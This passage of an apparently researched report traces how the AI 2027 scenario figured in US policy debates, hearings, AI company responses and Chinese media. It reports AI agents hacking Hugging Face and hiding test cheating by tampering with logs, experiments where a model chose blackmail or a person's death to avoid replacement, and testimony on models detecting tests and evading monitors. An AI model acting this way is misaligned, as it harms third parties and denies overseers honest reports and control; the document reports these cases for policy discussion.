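Both critics and defenders of the scenario have cited Vance's answer in Rome. Critics say the scenario failed with its most important reader, because he came away thinking about the danger of losing to China. Defenders reply that Washington had usually thought about new technology in terms of competition with China for more than a decade, and that it was remarkable for a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable at all. The defenders are right that the rivalry predates the scenario. But Douthat introduced the idea of a pause, and Vance only declined to rule it out, which he might have done even if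 he had never read AI 2027.

### The change after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that month that Trump's chief of staff would discuss the model with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. By May the administration was considering a formal government review of powerful models before release, similar to the Biden policy it had scrapped. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 120 companies use Mythos instead of about 50.

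Casey Newton, who had co-hosted an interview with Kokotajlo on *Hard Fork*, attributed this reversal to Mythos in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* and did not mention AI 2027. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which could bias his view of how much the company's model mattered, but the order of events supports his explanation. Officials had dismissed such fears for a year after the scenario was published, then changed course within weeks of the model's arrival. They could also test the danger themselves, as the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

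Officials did discuss one proposal that resembles the scenario, a working group of technology executives and government officials to examine how to oversee new models. AI 2027 includes a similar joint committee. But there were closer precedents. Biden's order had required companies to share their safety tests with the government, and officials told *The New York Times* that the new process might look like one Britain was developing. The scenario may have helped some officials recognise the situation when it came, but none of those quoted said so.

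On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an executive order called "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security". His January 2025 order, issued three days after he revoked Biden's, was called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The new title mentioned both security and innovation, but Trump still had no interest in slowing down. On 12 September Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. When reporters asked Trump about the proposed slowdown the next day, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins".

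Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, similarly called Trump's position "all gas, no brakes", and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, wrote that Trump and his allies considered the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *ترامب يرى «دجاجة تبيض ذهباً»* ("Trump sees 'a hen that lays gold'", 2026), reported that he called the fears a hoax but that the debate inside the White House was more complicated. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, joined the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in urging the government to slow the race. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, described their alliance as perhaps the strangest sight of the week.

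Vance sounded gloomier than the president. In September 2026 he spoke of "spiritual dark energy" around AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). By early December he was warning an audience at Samford University, in Alabama, that AI could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, according to Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026, in Russian). In Rome he had been optimistic about AI's effect on workers, expecting truck drivers to work better hours for higher wages.

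Vance therefore seems to have become much more pessimistic about AI and work in the year and a half after he mentioned reading the scenario. The delay makes AI 2027 an unlikely cause, because he already knew its argument when he was talking about bank tellers. Since then, AI had improved a lot and become an election issue. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, suspected a political motive and called Vance's position a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy as they looked beyond Trump.

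## What reached Congress

Members of Congress have discussed many of the dangers in AI 2027, but none seems to have named it in a hearing, a bill or a published statement. The scenario's ideas are easiest to recognise in two hearings. In June 2025, House members asked about superintelligence and AI that designs its own successors. In September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. He did not mention the scenario in his opening statement, and the senators were mainly concerned with an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in July.

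### The House hearing of June 2025

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the official transcript of a hearing that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held on 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after the scenario came out. The hearing's subtitle was "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and members spent most of the 100 minutes on chips, electricity, jobs and how to beat China.

Mark Beall, one of the three witnesses, asked lawmakers to think about China differently. Beall runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He said the United States was in two races: the familiar contest for economic and military advantage, and the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced AI.

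Beall still wanted America to win the first race, and he recommended deregulation, faster military use of AI and tighter control of chips. For the second, he urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI. He also thought the government should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and told his colleagues it showed a "rogue AI army". He said nobody should release an American or Chinese AGI before knowing it was safe. He was writing an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. In AI 2027, OpenBrain cannot tell whether its models are aligned, so a legal duty to align them would not be enough.

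Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, took up Beall's second race. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether an AI that escaped all government control could become an independent power that the whole world had to deal with. Her questions came closer than any others to the bargain between American and Chinese AIs in the scenario's race ending. But Tokuda had already used most of her five minutes on budget cuts and infrastructure, so she had to ask for written answers.

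Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, said he understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how the United States could "best harness" this while keeping it from China. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, replied that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Beall said the danger starts when an AI can build its successors, and called that a "very clear red line". Moran agreed, then said that America had to win the race. He understood the mechanism behind AI 2027's intelligence explosion but, like some readers of the scenario, treated it partly as a prize.

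The hearing transcript does not mention AI 2027 or any of its five authors. The year 2027 comes up only in remarks by Clark, who represented an AI company. He thought that companies could build AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027, and that the industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027.

The speakers often named the sources of their worries. Krishnamoorthi cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a bunker before releasing AGI, and an Anthropic experiment, published the week before, in which an AI let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked about another experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail. Clark told him not to worry, because companies study such behaviour and publish the results. "I am not sure I feel a lot better", Dunn said. Beall mentioned the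 warnings of prize-winning scientists and what people called "the San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI might arrive soon. AI 2027 may have contributed to that consensus, but many people in San Francisco already expected AGI soon when the scenario was published.

People who follow AI policy thought the hearing was a turning point. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, said lawmakers had shown an awareness "unthinkable just months ago", though it recalled a similar moment in spring 2023. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Mowshowitz was less impressed. He thought most of the discussion assumed that beating China was what mattered, and he thought Clark had held back about how serious the situation was.

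AI 2027 may have helped to change the conversation, as the timing fits, but it fits Anthropic's experiments at least as well, and members cited those. An adviser or a witness may have passed on the scenario's argument, but nobody at the hearing said so.

### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Fifteen months later, senators had a real incident to discuss. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported how Chris Painter, the president of METR, described the incident to the subcommittee. He said around 1,200 agents joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The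 agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

AI 2027 also depicts AIs that coordinate with one another and hide it from the company, but the motives seem different. Agent-4 sabotages research so that its successor will be loyal to it, while these agents were trying to get through a test without being caught.

The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) gives the hearing's full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The subcommittee responsible for disaster management held it on 30 September, with Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, as chair. Besides Kokotajlo and Painter, the witnesses were Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception; Paul Ohm, a law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm.

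Kokotajlo argued that the incident was a small version of what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic automated AI research. The companies would then have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He said people are now like managers with AI employees. After automation, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs' explanations to know what was going on.

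He said that AIs already pursue goals nobody gave them and sometimes hide it, and that people were becoming less able to notice, for these reasons:

- AIs increasingly know when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon reveal little about how they behave elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable.
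- AIs are becoming superhuman hackers, so a misaligned one might successfully destroy the evidence against it.

The agents in the July incident had received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. Kokotajlo took this as a sign that the industry could believe it had solved a problem when it had only covered it up.

Hobbhahn supported the point about written reasoning. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how far away AIs were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and they had no reliable way to deal with it. This also matters for the scenario's happier ending, which depends on OpenBrain going back to models that reason in plain English.

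### What he asked for

Kokotajlo first recommended far more transparency. He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose to outsiders their logs of incidents, how much computing power goes to alignment and control research, and information that would help people measure and predict improvements in AI.

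The second recommendation was to move computing power away from automating AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development. He suggested reducing this to something like 10%, which would leave more for safety research and for serving customers, and would lower prices. A percentage limit would have only a temporary effect if a company's total computing power kept growing. If the total doubled every year, the 10% share would be as large as the old 50% share in about two years and four months. Someone who thinks companies could automate research at any time would consider that a substantial delay.

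He wanted the government to intervene because the heads of the companies had agreed to slow down but, in his view, had not yet meaningfully done so. He said senators could judge this by whether progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic visibly slowed. Outsiders could not check that without the information in his first recommendation, so his second recommendation depends on the first.

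### How the senators responded

Hawley was more interested in who should pay, and summarised his position as "If you break it, you pay for it." He said he was unsure that AI would lead to human extinction but deeply worried about attacks by agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he planned a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Ohm wanted Congress to go further in the most serious cases and impose strict liability, which doesn't require victims to prove that the company was at fault. He noted that criminal laws against hacking often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI.

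Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but courts can act only after someone discovers the harm. Kokotajlo's main fear was that, in a year or two, nobody would discover it in time.

His call for transparency was closer to the senators' own questions. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked witnesses about incident reporting and openness in the industry. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that the public might never hear about many incidents and did not want to rely on companies' voluntary commitments.

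Some members of Congress raised the same objection to slowing down that Vance had raised in Rome. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said "we're not going to see China pause". Rick Scott, another Florida Republican, repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the worry and thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place".

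Gallego gave the most direct reply, doubting that a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. This is a good reason to think that Beijing would want to control its AI and might therefore be interested in an agreement, but it does not show that Beijing could control it. In AI 2027, the Chinese government wants control as much as anyone and still loses it. Kokotajlo had also offered senators an answer to Ernst. LaCasse reports that he expected limits on American companies' research to slow China too, which is plausible if Chinese developers learn a lot from American models.

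### Why the subcommittee heard from him

Hawley's investigation began about three weeks before the hearing, with a letter to Sam Altman. CyberScoop reported that the senator accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its late-August technical report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes another of his reasons, that three Anthropic researchers had just said publicly that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Since his reported reasons were a recent attack and recent warnings from inside a leading company, the hearing would almost certainly have taken place even if nobody had written AI 2027.

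The scenario better explains Kokotajlo's presence among the five witnesses. The AI Futures Project is a small organisation, and AI 2027 had made it well known. But Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI, the company under investigation, and had resigned in protest. Both he and Liu described him by his past and present jobs, without mentioning the scenario. Hawley does not seem to have explained why he chose Kokotajlo. AI 2027 probably made the invitation more likely, though a different former OpenAI employee might have given similar evidence.

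His two recommendations also drew more on AI 2040 than on AI 2027. Axios had reported versions of both recommendations in July, when AI 2040 came out.

### References by members of Congress

It helps to separate people who name AI 2027 from people who use its ideas and people who simply share its concerns:

| Connection | Examples in Congress |
|---|---|
| Naming the scenario | No known example from a member |
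| Using its ideas | Kokotajlo's testimony; possibly Moran's question about automated research and Tokuda's about an AI independent of any state |
| Sharing its concerns | Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act, Hawley's investigation, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence |

Kokotajlo is the only clear case in the second row, because he helped to write the scenario. Moran and Tokuda could have come across the same ideas in many other places, including Beall's testimony that morning. The first row is empty because there is no known public statement from Congress comparable to Vance's. Members may still have read AI 2027 without mentioning it, and their staff read more than they do.

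Even the concerns that members of Congress share with AI 2027 often have a different emphasis. In a Senate speech on 25 February, Sanders described AI as part of the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026). He called for a moratorium to make AI safe, but also to protect workers and the environment and keep electricity bills down. In September he convened a private briefing for senators. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the announced speakers as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, none of whom wrote AI 2027.

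Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, shared the scenario's alarm but was thinking about a much longer period. An article on Rep. Dave Min's office website about a House discussion of AI quotes his fear that Congress would fail to act and that in ten years "the house is on fire".

### Bills without a majority

By September 2026 members had proposed several ways to make AI safer. None of the measures below had become law by the end of that month:

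| Proposal | Sponsors | Main effect | State in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Companies must be able to shut down powerful models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to | No floor vote |
| Testing programme | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department would test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control | No floor vote |
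| Rules for large developers | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Companies must publish safety frameworks, and states could not enforce their own laws on AI development for three years | No floor vote |
| Senate Commerce bill | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Not yet public | Under negotiation |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Would ban superintelligent AI | Announced, support unclear |
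| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others | Planned |

The testing programme resembles the one Beall requested in 2025, though he wanted his classified. The kill switch has a clearer cause. DW reported that Ted Lieu and Moran introduced their bill the day after Altman admitted the Hugging Face breach, and a news article on Lieu's office website (2026) quotes Lieu saying that further hacks made it more urgent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders also cited the attack.

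A kill switch would help in some of the situations AI 2027 describes, but in the race ending the Oversight Committee can shut down Agent-4 and chooses not to. The Lieu–Moran bill would let the government overrule a company that made that choice, but officials would probably use that power only if they were less worried about China than the company was.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that in mid-September, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, neither party had united behind a plan and some members doubted Congress needed to act at all. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax but wanted the industry to write the first rules.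 Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week.

Democrats were divided over the Obernolte–Trahan bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing, while others disliked the bill's limits on state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and was not part of the negotiations over Thune's bill.

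The companies were divided as well. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Commerce Committee talks, while Anthropic and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. A few days earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had cited sources who said this was the only bill with a chance before 2027. But Thune, the Senate majority leader and one of the bill's authors, wasn't sure it would make any progress. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI measure to reach a vote in the weeks before the midterm elections.

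On 29 September, the day before Kokotajlo testified, AI executives met Trump and Johnson at the White House and signed a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding". At the hearing, Kim said there was a growing understanding that promises like this would be "empty declarations" without outside input.

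## How people at AI companies responded

Staff at AI companies commented on drafts of AI 2027, and its authors spoke at OpenAI within weeks of publishing it. Two Anthropic employees gave the fullest public responses by named staff. One praised the scenario highly, and the other worried that forecasts like it make bad outcomes more likely. Critics outside the companies said the scenario served as an advertisement for those companies. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model, a step that one of the scenario's authors thought would hold back dangerous AI by only two or three days.

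### Contact with company staff

Kokotajlo has said that people at AI companies were among the hundred or so who commented on AI 2027 before publication, but he has not said how many there were or which companies they worked for. After publication, the team gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, according to a spring roundup by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The OpenAI talk is the most surprising, because Kokotajlo had resigned from the company a year earlier and publicly criticised it. Some people there evidently wanted to hear from the team, but there seems to be no public account of who came or what they said.

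In a 2025 podcast interview, Kokotajlo said security experts at major AI companies had told him that the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated their systems and could take what it wanted. The experts were describing their employers rather than reviewing AI 2027, but if he reported their views accurately, they would not have found the scenario's theft of Agent-2 far-fetched.

### Clark's praise

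On 14 April, eleven days after the scenario came out, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, called it "very, very good" in *Import AI 408*, an issue of his personal newsletter about AI research (Clark, 2025). He thought much of it would probably come true. People had talked about it so much that he expected most of his readers to have read it already.

Clark found it believable and "deeply worrying" that governments in the story do little beyond building infrastructure for the companies, adding security and eventually negotiating treaties, and have almost no part in inventing the technology. He understated their role a little, since officials sit on the committee that decides what to do about Agent-4, and in one ending the president shuts down rival projects. But officials step in only after a company has built the dangerous system, which is close to his complaint.

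The same issue of the newsletter contained a reason for caution. Clark thought that a system built by Sakana AI and two universities to write research papers by itself was not yet producing important insights. One of the three papers it submitted to a conference workshop scored well enough to get in, but Clark read it and found that it basically reported an idea that hadn't worked. In AI 2027, AI overtakes the best human researchers a little over two years later, so Clark must have been judging the direction of progress rather than the tools of April 2025.

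Clark's approval also fitted what Anthropic, his employer, already expected. In March 2025, the company told the White House science office that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 and would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which doubted the date, described Anthropic as the only AI company its author knew of with an official forecast for AGI. Unlike Clark's newsletter, the forecast was a company position, but it shows that senior people at Anthropic were thinking about 2027 without prompting from AI 2027.

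### Huang's criticism

Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, thought the scenario could do harm. Soon after it came out, Huang wrote in a social media post that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Jessica reprinted the post in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a piece for the magazine Reboot that includes a long interview with Huang about it.

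Huang argued that a forecast can affect what it predicts. When people with impressive credentials publish one detailed path to superintelligence, readers who know little about AI may conclude that it is more or less inevitable and that they have no say in it. Huang compared this to venture capital, where excitement about a product attracts the money that makes it succeed. Jessica suggested an example of a forecast undermining itself. Some people think that predictions of an easy victory for Hillary Clinton in 2016 kept her supporters at home, though Jessica admitted that this was an explanation after the fact. Huang also knew someone working in AI safety who found AI 2027 depressing and discouraging.

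The scenario also gave Huang no idea of what to do, even though Huang's job is to study AI's effects on society. Humanity goes extinct or enters a golden age depending on whether the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 or 4–6, so two people decide the outcome and everyone else watches. Huang would have preferred a page where readers could try different decisions at many points and see the consequences, as players do in the tabletop exercises behind the scenario. Jessica said AI 2027 was as if a climate scientist had written a novel about global warming and recommended nothing.

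Huang also doubted that safety researchers, the people most afraid of misaligned AI, would let AIs take over their work without enough checks. Another doubt was that businesses would replace their staff as soon as AI was good enough, since managers would have to make that choice. The story partly answers the first objection, because OpenBrain's safety researchers do raise the alarm and, in the race ending, the committee overrules them. The second objection is harder to answer from the story.

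Many forecasters will recognise Huang's complaint about uncertainty. If the range of possible outcomes would fill the whole graph, readers will remember a single line drawn through it, and a warning about wide margins comes too late to change that. The front-page chart that puts the fictional Agent-1 beside GPT-3 and GPT-4 is open to this criticism, as is the year in the title.

Kokotajlo replied to the post, and Huang described the exchange as friendly. As Huang recalled it, Kokotajlo said the authors did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. He said they would offer a positive vision and policy recommendations later, because these would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than getting a few powerful people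 to use their influence.

Huang accepted some of this but thought he probably underrated his influence, and asked why the team had not waited to publish the scenario and the recommendations together. The recommendations appeared in AI 2040, fifteen months after AI 2027. By then the 80,000 Hours film alone had more than 10 million views, and most of that audience had seen the danger without the team's proposals for avoiding it. But waiting until July 2026 would have meant losing fifteen months of public discussion, and nobody has shown that the scenario made any company build AI faster.

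Clark and Huang disagreed with each other, and both were speaking for themselves, so neither view should be treated as Anthropic's. Named employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have said less about the scenario in public. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, disputed Kokotajlo's forecasts in their November 2026 debate, but he had argued for later dates before he worked there. None of the three companies seems to have published an official response to AI 2027.

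### The charge that it is marketing

In May 2025, Marcus called texts like AI 2027 "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, and he repeated this late that year when the authors moved their dates. He argued that the companies want people to believe AGI is imminent so they can raise enormous sums. When an outside group with a gift for science fiction tells the same story, he wrote, it distracts people from the flaws in the companies' version and gives more power to those racing hardest. He guessed that Sam Altman had enjoyed AI 2027, but he did not name any investor or company that had used it.

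An investor can discount the scenario's ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone, and still be impressed by the middle, where one company's software does the work of the best human programmers on a vast scale. The charge that the scenario works as an advertisement therefore does not require its authors to have meant to help anyone.

Another critic thought the story favoured OpenAI in particular. OpenBrain looks a lot like OpenAI, its American rivals hardly matter, and in the slowdown ending the government shuts those rivals down and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, while American AI may turn out safe, so protecting humanity and helping an American company win begin to look like the same thing. The critic suspected that OpenAI's outlook had shaped the authors' views. A company that wants government funding and little regulation benefits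 from talk of an arms race, and its employees hear a lot of it.

Defenders replied that the plot would work with a different company in the lead. The critic disagreed, arguing that Google, for example, would be more likely to keep a much better model for internal use than to sell it. A friendlier reviewer, in Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*, also thought the scenario could be read as fiction that grew out of the AI companies' intellectual world, but still recommended it.

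AI 2027 says that it is not a recommendation and that Kokotajlo and his colleagues hope the scenario does not happen. This is a good answer to anyone who questions their motives, but it doesn't determine how investors read the story. The front page also quotes Altman on superintelligence and the "glorious future", so some readers may have taken the scenario as independent confirmation that the companies' promises were realistic.

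Kokotajlo was ready to lose his shares when he broke with OpenAI, which is also hard to reconcile with a wish to promote the company. The critic who saw a business plan in the story was unconvinced and argued that someone can leave over one serious disagreement and still share most of the company's assumptions. The critic added that the dispute looked, from a distance, like an argument about minor changes to OpenAI's bureaucracy. Someone who knew Kokotajlo earlier answered that he had held broadly similar views, in detail, before he joined. His 2021 post, written before OpenAI hired him, supports this.

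The authors' later proposals don't fit the charge well. Axios reported that AI 2040 proposes spreading power over more companies and countries, the opposite of what happens to OpenBrain's rivals in AI 2027. Kokotajlo also asked senators to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, a policy that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would be likely to promote to investors.

Marcus's view would have stronger support if a fund manager had cited AI 2027 or a company had used it to raise money, but no such case seems to be public. The closest example is Clark, a senior Anthropic executive, who used his newsletter to urge people to read the scenario. This gives some support to the guess that people at the companies liked it, but Clark recommended it partly because it explains why AI frightens people, and he concluded that governments were doing too little.

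Investors were also keen on AI companies before they could have read the scenario, as the high valuation of Safe Superintelligence suggests. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A market that size makes sense only if AI takes over much of the world's work, so Marcus is right that belief in very powerful AI helps companies raise money. But Anthropic was predicting such AI before AI 2027 came out.

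AI 2027 would be poor advertising for AI companies with the general public. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenAI's net approval rating in spring 2025 at −24 and expected it to fall further as people lost their jobs.

### Can any company decision be traced to it?

Several things that AI companies or their staff have done resemble the plot:

| Action | Similar event in AI 2027 | What is known about the cause |
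|---|---|---|
| Anthropic predicts powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 (March 2025) | Superhuman AI arrives in 2027 | It came before the scenario and cited an earlier essay by Dario Amodei |
| OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher, August 2027 | No known link |
| Employees ask for ways to pace automated AI development (summer 2026) | OpenBrain's researchers sound the alarm | No known link |
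| Amodei calls for slower progress (September 2026) | Slowdown ending | He cites the speed of AI progress since the summer |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November 2026) | OpenBrain pauses for a few months | He cites a need for better security and alignment |

A decision counts as influenced by AI 2027 only if it differs from what the company was already going to do and someone involved gave AI 2027 as a reason. Nothing in the table meets both conditions.

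OpenAI's goal of automating AI research is the closest match to the plot of AI 2027. The scenario may have drawn on ideas from OpenAI and other AI companies, though a reader who learned of the goal after reading AI 2027 could easily think OpenAI was following the scenario. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, and the scenario's front page cites predictions by AI companies' chief executives. Even without copying, a company that wants to automate AI research and a former employee who expects it to succeed will describe similar futures.

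In the employees' letter, 1,224 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one immediately. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the letter as unmistakable evidence that many of them expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. Some signatories had surely read AI 2027, but by then they could also see AI doing more and more of their own work.

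Anthropic's chief executive used nearly the same phrase soon afterwards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that the industry must slow down. The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer. A statement about what changed someone's mind can show influence, but Amodei cited events more than a year after AI 2027. He had also worked on AI's risks since 2016.

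Amodei's November essay may also have drawn on the AI 2027 team's later work. It calls for a "waiting period", during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei called this a promising proposal. The team, the AI Futures Project, had already written about the idea, partly under the name "deployment lags", and welcomed the proposal without claiming that he had taken it from them. If he did, AI 2027 may have helped indirectly by making its authors well known.

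### What the authors made of Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported that OpenAI had echoed Amodei's call for guardrails.

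The next day, the AI Futures Project published its assessment, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which called the essay a step in the right direction. But the team's model gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff and existing models can keep working, so pretraining may start later but with better methods.

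Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race and Lifland was measuring how much time it gives everyone else, which can be very little even when a company loses much of its lead.

Lifland rated another of Anthropic's measures more highly. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. According to the forecasting model, doing this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period works better than a single postponement because it applies to each new model, so the delays add up. The 60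 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Lifland called this helpful but wanted a longer wait. He had generously assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they come from the team's own model, so people who doubt how that model represents AI speeding up research have reason to doubt the figures. The two or three days also cover only the postponed training. A LessWrong reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safer.

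Lifland and Amodei agree on a good deal of policy. Both want companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. They also want mandatory outside testing and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and they think the government should be able to block a model. Lifland expected disputes over these decisions because the science of measuring the risks is still poor, but he preferred such disputes to trusting companies to judge their own work.

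Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to pause AI development. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the two governments then to negotiate a slowdown. Under his proposal, American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international agreements. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not do it alone.

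Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote in 2026 that the US government could already require companies to pace frontier development, with "little setup time", rather than wait for them to act. Karpf, who has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, also objected to leaving the pace of development to Amodei, whose company was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow.

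## Coverage in Chinese-language media

Chinese technology writers began summarising AI 2027 within a day of its publication, and Chinese coverage of it has probably drawn more than a million views since. Some of the first summaries left out China altogether, including the spies who steal an American model and the company that comes second in the race. Two studies of the coverage attribute this mainly to caution among writers and editors, though neither reports asking any of them.

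### The first four days

The best record of the early coverage is *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a survey posted on LessWrong in spring 2025. The researchers searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, then used Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find sites they had missed. They focused on 4 to 7 April and described nine items in detail.

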